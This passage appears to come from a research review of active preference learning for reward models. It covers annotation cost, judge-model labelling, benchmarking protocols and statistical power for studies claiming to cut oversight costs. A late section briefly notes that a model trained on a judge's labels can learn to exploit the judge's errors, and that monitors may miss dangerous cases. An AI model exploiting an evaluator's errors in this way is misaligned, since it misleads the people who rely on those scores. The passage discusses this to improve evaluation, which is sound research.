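Generating the candidates can take much more computation. Melikidze and colleagues, who generated 30 responses per prompt, say their method saves mainly on annotation, not on generating responses. Their project used about 200,000 GPU-hours, though that total includes failed runs and many tests that a team using the finished method could skip.

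### What a simulated annotator leaves out

Most studies of active preference learning can't measure human time, because a model supplies the labels. Melikidze and colleagues used a judge model because human annotation at their scale would have been too slow and expensive. They list an interface for human annotators as future work. A judge model doesn't get tired, and it takes about as long to label a near-tie as an easy pair of the same length.

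Gleave and Irving, Zhao and Jun, and Belakaria and colleagues used recorded human labels, which include real disagreement, but they counted every label as the same amount of work. Their experiments also can't show whether people would have judged differently if a selection rule had given them hundreds of difficult pairs in a row. A limited search found no study in which live annotators judged both actively chosen and randomly chosen pairs of language-model responses.

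Real annotators take shortcuts. Gleave and Irving describe an earlier project in which Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 comparisons of article summaries and ended up with a model that copied the opening sentences. Ziegler and colleagues blamed time pressure, saying labellers favoured copied sentences because they are easy to recognise as accurate. An active method that sends people mostly hard pairs might encourage such shortcuts, and a simulator that answers from a fixed reward model would never show the problem.

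Reward models usually assume that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) examines how closely real annotators meet this assumption and how to motivate them to do so. If annotators vary in care and attention, checking their work and paying them well could improve a dataset as much as choosing better pairs, and the two should compete for the same budget.

### Why teams seldom use active learning

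Surveys of people who work on language processing suggest that doubts about the savings are common. In *A Web Survey on the Use of Active Learning*, Tomanek and Olsson (2009) asked about using active learning to annotate text. *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (2025) surveyed people in both universities and industry. According to Gonsior and colleagues, both surveys found that people don't use active learning because it is complicated to set up and they don't trust it to work. Gonsior and colleagues add that it is still rarely used in practice, although researchers have known about it for decades.

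Both reasons make sense given the cost account. In the example, the active method saves 3,000 minutes, or 50 hours, of labelling. An engineer could easily spend a week setting up the selection rule and the retraining loop, which would probably cost more than 50 hours of an ordinary annotator's time. With ten times as many labels and the same tuning cost, the saving is 800 hours, and the effort is much easier to justify. However, we can't tell from the surveys whether active learning would have saved the respondents money, and a university labelling project may have different costs from a company that trains language models.

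### Sharing the work with a judge model

A team can also save human time by having a model label some or all of the pairs. This could save far more than choosing pairs carefully, but only if the model's labels are good enough. Melikidze and colleagues checked their judge model against human labels from AlpacaEval and found that it agreed with 62.7% of them, which is low even allowing for disagreement among people.

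Better instructions may help language models label preference pairs. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, the models' labels improved when each pair came with a written description of the relevant preference. People can therefore contribute by explaining what they want as well as by judging pairs, but the time they spend writing or checking explanations should also be counted as human work.

A compromise is to let a judge model label the pairs it is confident about and send the rest to people. Suppose a pool has 10,000 pairs, and the judge would agree with human labels on 90% of the half it is more confident about and 60% of the other half. If people label a random 5,000 pairs and the judge labels the rest, the judge's labels differ from human labels on 25% of the pairs it labels, or 12.5% of the pool. If people label the half the judge is less confident about instead, the judge's labels differ on 5%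 of the pool.

Random routing could also reach 5%, but people would have to label 8,000 pairs. Choosing the uncertain pairs therefore gives a label ratio of 5,000/8,000, or about 0.63. If uncertain pairs take three minutes each and the average pair takes two, choosing the uncertain pairs takes 15,000 minutes and random routing takes 16,000, a saving of about 6%. Most of the reduction from 20,000 minutes comes from using the judge at all, since random routing already saves 4,000 minutes.

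This calculation treats the human label as correct, which is most doubtful for the uncertain pairs. If two people would often disagree about those pairs, a human label may be little better than the judge's.

Routing also needs a judge whose confidence varies with the difficulty of the pair. Melikidze and colleagues found that asking their judge to reason before scoring made it overconfident. For about 88% of prompts, it put all of its probability on a single score for every aspect of both responses, which would have given a routing rule little basis for telling hard pairs from easy ones. The judge's agreement with the preferences already in the dataset also fell, from 76.7% to 73.5%.

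Two studies of language models use this kind of routing, but neither measures human time. Singhal and colleagues' AERO beat a version with random routing, but a reward model supplied the labels in place of people. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, send cases where a reward model is uncertain to a stronger judge model, which handles unfamiliar inputs better but takes much more computation. That computation doesn't depend on how hard a person would find the pair.

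### When the model is replaced

Labels that save work on one model can add work on the next. Lowell and colleagues found with text classifiers that examples chosen for one model can be less useful than random examples for training another. In the example, the active team saved 3,000 minutes, enough to label 1,500 random comparisons. If its next model needs the equivalent of 10,000 random comparisons, the labels it already has must be worth at least 8,500 random ones for the team to avoid falling behind.

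If the 6,000 labels the team collected, including those for tuning, help the new model no more than 6,000 random ones would, the team has to add 4,000 more. That takes 8,000 minutes and brings its total to 25,000, compared with 20,000 for a team that labelled at random and reused everything. If the new model learns as much from the chosen pairs as the old one did, the team keeps its original saving.

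Randomly sampled preference data can also lose value, because the responses come from the old model and the new one may write quite differently. A team that collects fresh comparisons for every model loses less from specialised labels but pays for labelling each time. Even a 15% saving would recur for that team with each new model, provided the selection rule doesn't need tuning again.

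## What should a study show before it is credited with cutting the cost of oversight?

A study deserves credit for reducing the work of oversight if it shows that people spent less time to reach the same result and that the choice of examples caused the saving. Few studies of language models come close to showing both. Several groups have published rules for testing active learning, mostly for image classifiers. They agree that the random baseline should get the same data and training as the active method, but they disagree about how to tune the models and how many times to repeat a run.

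### The protocols so far

Munjal and colleagues set the most demanding rules for tuning. Each time new labels arrive, they try 50 random combinations of training settings for each method and keep the best. Their main experiments train models at four label budgets, so each method needs 200 models for each of five starting sets. They also recommend using strong regularisation, testing the chosen labels on a second type of network, and publishing the list of examples each method picked.

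Lüth and colleagues tune three settings once, before active learning begins. They test each method at three label budgets and on datasets they didn't use in development. Ji, Kaestner and colleagues (2023) skip tuning in *Randomness is the Root of All Evil*. They recommend a standard network, a fixed learning rate, the same random seeds for every method, and one model of graphics processor (GPU) throughout.

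*A Cross-Domain Benchmark for Active Learning* tunes each network in advance on the fully labelled dataset, then runs every experiment 50 times. Kath and colleagues mainly address measurement. Their speed-up factor is a fitted label ratio, which is valid only if every method compared uses the same dataset, model and training.

| Protocol | Training settings | Runs per method | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
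| Munjal and colleagues | Retuned at every label budget | 25 | About 1,000 tuning models per method and dataset |
| Lüth and colleagues | Tuned once, on the starting labels | 3 | A validation set five times the size of the starting set |
| Ji and colleagues | Fixed defaults | 3 per comparison | Slower, exactly repeatable computation |
| *A Cross-Domain Benchmark for Active Learning* | Tuned once, on the whole dataset | 50 | 24,200 runs over four months on 30 to 40 GPUs |
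| Kath and colleagues | The same for every method | 5 to 30 | Little beyond the runs themselves |

### Retune, tune once or use defaults

Retuning may help because the training set changes as labels accumulate. In Munjal and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, it grew from 5,000 images to 20,000, and each round of selection made it less like a random sample. Settings that suit the first batch may therefore not suit the last. Lüth and colleagues ran into this problem when accuracy on two datasets dropped at around 7,000 labels.

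They still consider it impractical to retune every method at every budget. Their models were generally more accurate than Munjal and colleagues', although the two teams' main experiments used different networks. For a language model, the same search would require 200 fine-tuning runs per method for each starting set.

Ji and colleagues, who worked with large image datasets, defend a fixed learning rate of 0.1 by arguing that it doesn't change how the methods rank. *A Cross-Domain Benchmark for Active Learning* found that 0.1 was unsuitable for smaller datasets. Default settings can also leave the random baseline badly trained. After tuning the settings and adding strong regularisation, Munjal and colleagues found that active methods had little or no advantage over random sampling.

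Tuning on the whole labelled dataset avoids that weakness, but no team starting a project has such a dataset, as the benchmark's designers acknowledge. Their results show how methods compare when training goes well, but don't count the labels a team would need to tune it.

For preference data, a reasonable compromise is to tune the settings on randomly chosen pairs at the study's smallest and largest budgets, use those settings for every method, and retune only if validation accuracy falls as labels are added. This slightly favours random sampling, because the settings were fitted to random examples, so a win for the active method is more convincing.

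### Removing randomness or averaging over it

Ji and colleagues try to remove as much randomness as possible because they found that results depended on details outside the methods themselves. When they ran the same experiments on two types of Nvidia GPU, other methods significantly beat BADGE in about 8% of comparisons on one and 26% on the other. They used three runs and a 10% significance level, so two equally good methods would each seem to lose about 5% of the time, which is close to the 8% but far below the 26%.

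*A Cross-Domain Benchmark for Active Learning* allows more randomness between runs and averages the results over 50 of them. Labels chosen in one run may not suit even the same network with different starting weights, so a result from one seed may not hold for another. To show how much luck matters, the paper compares two sets of three runs drawn from the 50. On a dataset of gene sequences, TypiClust had an average rank of 5.7 in the first set, ahead of random sampling at 7.7, but ranked 10.0 in the second, behind random sampling at 9.3.

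*Towards Comparable Active Learning* (Werner, Burchert and Schmidt-Thieme, 2023), which describes an earlier version of the benchmark, found that fewer than ten runs gave unreliable results and that outliers disappeared only with 42 or more. The figure of 42 is less informative than it seems, because the researchers drew these sets from a pool of 50 runs. Any two sets of 42 share at least 34 runs, so they were bound to give similar averages.

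### How many runs a comparison needs

The number of runs depends on how much results vary and how small a difference matters. For a standard test with 5% significance and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference,

runs per method = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

σ is the standard deviation between runs, and δ is the difference to detect. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Munjal and colleagues found standard deviations of 1 to 2 accuracy points. With σ = 1.5 and δ = 1, the formula gives 2 × 2.8² × 1.5² / 1² = 35.3, which rounds up to 36 runs per method.

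Reversing the calculation shows what smaller studies can detect. The last column uses Stiennon and colleagues' learning curve for summaries, where each doubling of labels added 1.1 points.

| Runs per method | Smallest difference a study would usually detect | Label ratio it implies |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.4 points | 0.12 |
| 9 | 2.0 points | 0.28 |
| 36 | 1.0 point | 0.53 |
| 144 | 0.5 points | 0.73 |

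Studies in this field commonly use three runs, which on a curve this flat would reliably detect only savings of almost 90% or more. Even that is optimistic, because three runs give a poor estimate of σ. Munjal and colleagues' 25 runs could detect smaller savings. In a later version of their paper, choosing images by disagreement within an ensemble beat random sampling significantly in four of six tests, though most of the differences between methods were still too small to confirm.

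A statistically significant lead can still leave the saving very uncertain. If 36 runs per method show a lead of 1 point, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 1.7 points. On the summarisation curve, that range corresponds to label ratios from 0.34 to 0.82, so the method might save between about a fifth and two-thirds of the labels.

### Pairing the runs

Researchers can reduce the number of runs by pairing them. In each pair, the active and random runs begin with the same labelled examples and the same model weights, and see the prompts in the same order. A lucky start then helps both. If ρ is the correlation between the two results in a pair, the number of pairs needed is

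pairs = 2 × 2.8² × σ² × (1 − ρ) / δ²

With no correlation, this is again 36. A correlation of 0.5 reduces it to 18, and a correlation of 0.8 reduces it to 8, or about 10 after allowing for the difficulty of estimating the spread from so few pairs. Each new pair should use new seeds so that the average doesn't depend on one particular start.

Pairing is easy to get wrong in software. Most programs draw all their random numbers from one sequence, so if a selection rule uses one extra number, everything drawn after it changes, possibly including the starting weights. *A Cross-Domain Benchmark for Active Learning* solves this with separate sequences for the selection rule, the data and the model. Even then, the correlation between paired results probably falls as the two methods collect different labels, so researchers should estimate it from a few trial pairs before deciding how many pairs to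 run.

Repeating runs doesn't remove the error from a small test set. Suppose two reward models are tested on the same preference pairs, and on 20% of them one model is right and the other wrong. Detecting a one-point difference in accuracy then takes about 0.2 × 2.8² / 0.01² = 15,700 test pairs. Averaging over several runs of each method lowers that number, because some of the differences on individual pairs are due to chance and cancel out, but it could still exceed the number of training labels.

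### When a run is too expensive to repeat

Few teams can train a large language model 36 times. They can instead freeze the model and repeatedly train only a linear score on its features, as Zhao and Jun did in 50 runs. This measures the selection rule well for that kind of reward model, but the result may not carry over to one trained in full.

Another option is to run many repeats on a small model and check the result with a few on a large one. The check is essential because Liu and colleagues found that a rule which clearly helped a 1-billion-parameter model made almost no difference to one with 6.9 billion.

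Researchers can also test a method once on each of many combinations of model and dataset. If the method makes no difference, it has a 1 in 64 chance of winning all six of six independent comparisons, and a 1 in 32 chance of either winning or losing them all. Belakaria and colleagues' rules led in all six of their combinations, so the result is worth taking seriously even without many repeats. But those combinations shared models and data, so they weren't fully independent. This design shows whether a method usually helps and gives only a rough idea of how much.

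If the researchers can't afford any of this, they can still estimate σ from a cheaper experiment and report the range of savings consistent with their single run.

### The versions to compare

The most important comparison is with a random baseline that has the same pool, annotators, training and tuning. Using the same annotators matters as much as using the same training. Google Ads, for example, had experts label one set of adverts and a crowd label the other, so any difference between the two could come from the annotators. If researchers try 12 versions of an active method, they should also try 12 training settings for the random baseline, or choose among the 12 versions using data that they keep out of the final evaluation.

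When a new method changes several parts of the pipeline, each change needs its own test. DeepMind's pipeline combined selection with at least three other changes: frequent updates, an affirmative nudge, and training on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. Testing every combination of the four changes would take 16 versions. Removing one change at a time takes six: the old pipeline, the complete new one, and four with one part missing. But this smaller test can make two useful changes both look useless, because removing one has no effect if the other fixes the same problem.

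A study that uses DPO should also test DPO trained on free labels, such as always preferring the larger model's response. Melikidze and colleagues found that this could beat their best selection rules, and a method that halves the number of paid labels isn't much use if a team can do as well without paying for any.

### What to measure

The main result should be the label ratio at several performance levels, each with a confidence interval. If a study reports only one level, the researchers could pick a favorable one after seeing the learning curves, especially if the curves cross. They could fix the levels in advance at, say, a quarter, a half and three-quarters of the random baseline's total improvement. To calculate a 95% interval, they can draw pairs of runs at random with replacement, average the learning curves, recalculate the ratio, repeat this a thousand times, and take the middle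 95% of the ratios. If random sampling never reaches some level, the study can give only an upper limit on the ratio at that level.

Kath and colleagues' speed-up factor is a good summary when the ratio is fairly steady. They found that their assumptions held with different starting sets and batch sizes, so the factor can also be used to compare studies that differ only in those respects.

The study should cover several datasets, because selection rules that work well on one often work poorly on another. It should also test small and large label budgets and more than one batch size. The researchers should keep at least one dataset out of development, as Lüth and colleagues did, and fix every setting before they use it.

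Training a second model on the chosen labels is also worthwhile, since preference data may outlast the model that selected it. Munjal and colleagues used one network to choose 40% of CIFAR-10 and trained a different network on those images. The second network reached 85.1% accuracy with images chosen by coreset, compared with 80.7% with random images. With strong regularisation, the scores were 92.9% and 91.8%. These results are more encouraging than Lowell and colleagues' results with text, where training on examples chosen by another model usually worked less well than training on randomly chosen ones.

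The test set has to be a random sample of the cases the model will face. McEwen and colleagues point out that labels chosen for training are unsuitable for testing a model, adjusting its confidence or setting a threshold for flagging cases. Uncertainty sampling collects hard cases, for example, so error rates measured on them are too high. Choosing test cases actively can sometimes give a precise estimate with fewer labels, provided the team corrects for their different chances of selection.

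### Counting the people's work

McEwen and colleagues call a study "budget-complete" only if it counts the labels needed to check the model as well as those used to train it. Lüth and colleagues' largest CIFAR-10 experiments start with 1,000 training labels but use another 5,000 for validation. If a method needs 5,000 training labels where random sampling needs 10,000, and both need those 5,000 validation labels, the total falls from 15,000 to 10,000, a saving of a third instead of a half. Labels used to choose between selection rules should count too.

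The study should also record how long annotators take to judge each comparison, which needn't take much work. Judging 200 random comparisons at two minutes each and 200 chosen by the method at three minutes each would take about 17 hours. If the standard deviation of the times in each group is about equal to the group's average, which is a guess, the ratio of the two averages will have a standard error of roughly 10%, precise enough to tell whether chosen comparisons take 50% longer. The annotators should see both kinds in a shuffled order, so that practice speeds up both equally, and should not know which is which.

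A small live test can't show whether people's answers become less consistent after weeks of difficult comparisons. To test this, the researchers would need to have some people judge the same comparisons again later.

### What oversight needs in particular

A study should report severe errors separately, because average accuracy can rise even as those errors become more common. Suppose 1% of the cases a monitor reviews are dangerous. A new method raises the monitor's accuracy on ordinary cases from 80% to 82% but lowers it on dangerous cases from 90% to 50%. Overall accuracy still rises from 80.1% to 81.7%.

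A random test set alone usually has too few dangerous cases. If 1% of cases are dangerous, 1,000 random cases would include about 10. Even if a model makes no severe errors in 1,000 random cases, the true rate could still be about 3 in 1,000, or 3,000 in a million responses, because the upper 95% limit after n cases without an error is about 3/n. Researchers can add a set of dangerous cases collected on purpose. With 300 of these, they could reliably distinguish a model that catches 90% from one that catches 80%. They should keep this set separate from the random one, because it can't be used to estimate how common such cases are.

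A study that trains on a judge model's labels also needs a different evaluator to test the result. Training rewards whatever the judge scores highly, even when the score is wrong, so the same judge can't reveal that the model has learned to exploit its errors. People are the best evaluators, even if they check only a few hundred responses. A second judge model is cheaper, but it may share the first one's weaknesses if the two were trained on similar data.

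Finally, the researchers should check that preference training hasn't damaged the model's general abilities. Oh and colleagues saw scores on standard benchmarks fall sharply while the win rate rose. Such collapses may happen in only some runs, so the study should report each run's results as well as the average. If a method has a 10% chance of collapsing in each run, there is a 73% chance that three runs will include no collapse, and researchers would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

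### Five studies compared with the standard

| | Gleave and Irving | Oh and colleagues | ActiveUltraFeedback | *Efficient Exploration at Scale* | Google Ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched random baseline | Yes | Yes | Partly: tuned only the active rules | Yes | No |
| Other changes tested separately | None to test | None to test | Partly | Partly | No |
| Label ratio with an interval | No | No | Rough ratio only | Ratio to offline training only | Reduction only |
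| Range of data and budgets | One dataset, two budgets | Three aims, one main budget | Four prompt collections, several budgets | Many budgets | Two tasks, one budget |
| Test cases not chosen by the method | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human minutes counted | No | No | No | No | No |
| Live annotators | No, recorded labels | No | No | No | Yes, but not for random adverts chosen for comparison |
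| Severe errors reported separately | No | No | No | No | No |
| Evaluation independent of the training judge | Yes, human labels | Benchmarks only | Mostly | No | Yes, human labels |
| General ability checked | Not relevant | Yes | Yes | No | Not relevant |

Gleave and Irving ran the cleanest comparison, but with five runs they could easily have missed a useful saving. DeepMind and Google Ads claim the largest savings but have the weakest evidence about what caused them. The rows on human time and severe errors have "No" in every column, and both are central to judging whether oversight has become cheaper without becoming worse.

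### Is this too strict?

A standard like this could stop useful engineering. Testing six versions of a pipeline on three datasets, with 36 runs per combination, takes 648 training runs. At a hypothetical $200 per run, the experiment would cost about $130,000. Halving a set of 10,000 labels that cost $1 each saves $5,000. No sensible team would pay for the full experiment to decide whether to halve its labels, and if only large laboratories could afford it, smaller groups could not publish.

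Researchers can avoid many of these runs by sharing their baselines. *A Cross-Domain Benchmark for Active Learning* needed 24,200 runs for 11 methods, but someone adding another method needs only 2,200 because the random results already exist. The full standard makes sense only for a general claim that selection saves labels. A company that replaces its whole pipeline and gets the same quality with a tenth of the labels has saved money, whatever the reason. It needs to know the reason only if it wants to drop the expensive parts or use the method elsewhere.

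A team that only has to choose a method needs much less evidence. Suppose the active method is really better by 1 point, σ is 1.5 and the correlation within pairs is 0.5. Three pairs of runs would give a statistically significant result only about 11% of the time, but choosing the method with the higher average would be right about 88% of the time. Wrong choices usually lose little, because they are most likely when the methods are nearly equal.

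The team can first calculate the break-even label ratio, which takes a few minutes. If the project is so small that tuning would cost more than selection could save, random sampling is the better choice. Otherwise, the team can run three to five pairs on the most similar labeled dataset, at the budget it expects to use, and drop any rule that doesn't beat random sampling.

The team can use the first 1,000 labels of the real project as a trial. It shuffles together 500 random comparisons and 500 chosen by the method, and times how long each takes to label. It then trims the slower set until both sets took the same total time, trains one model on each, and tests both models on separate random comparisons. A single trial is noisy, so it can reveal a bad failure or very slow labelling but can't confirm a small gain.

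The trial wastes little, because all 1,000 labels go into the final training set. If the selection rule's true label ratio is 0.6, each chosen label is worth about 1.67 random ones, so choosing 500 of the labels at random instead of by the rule loses the equivalent of about 330 random labels. If the rule is useless and its comparisons take an extra minute each, the team loses about eight hours of annotators' time.
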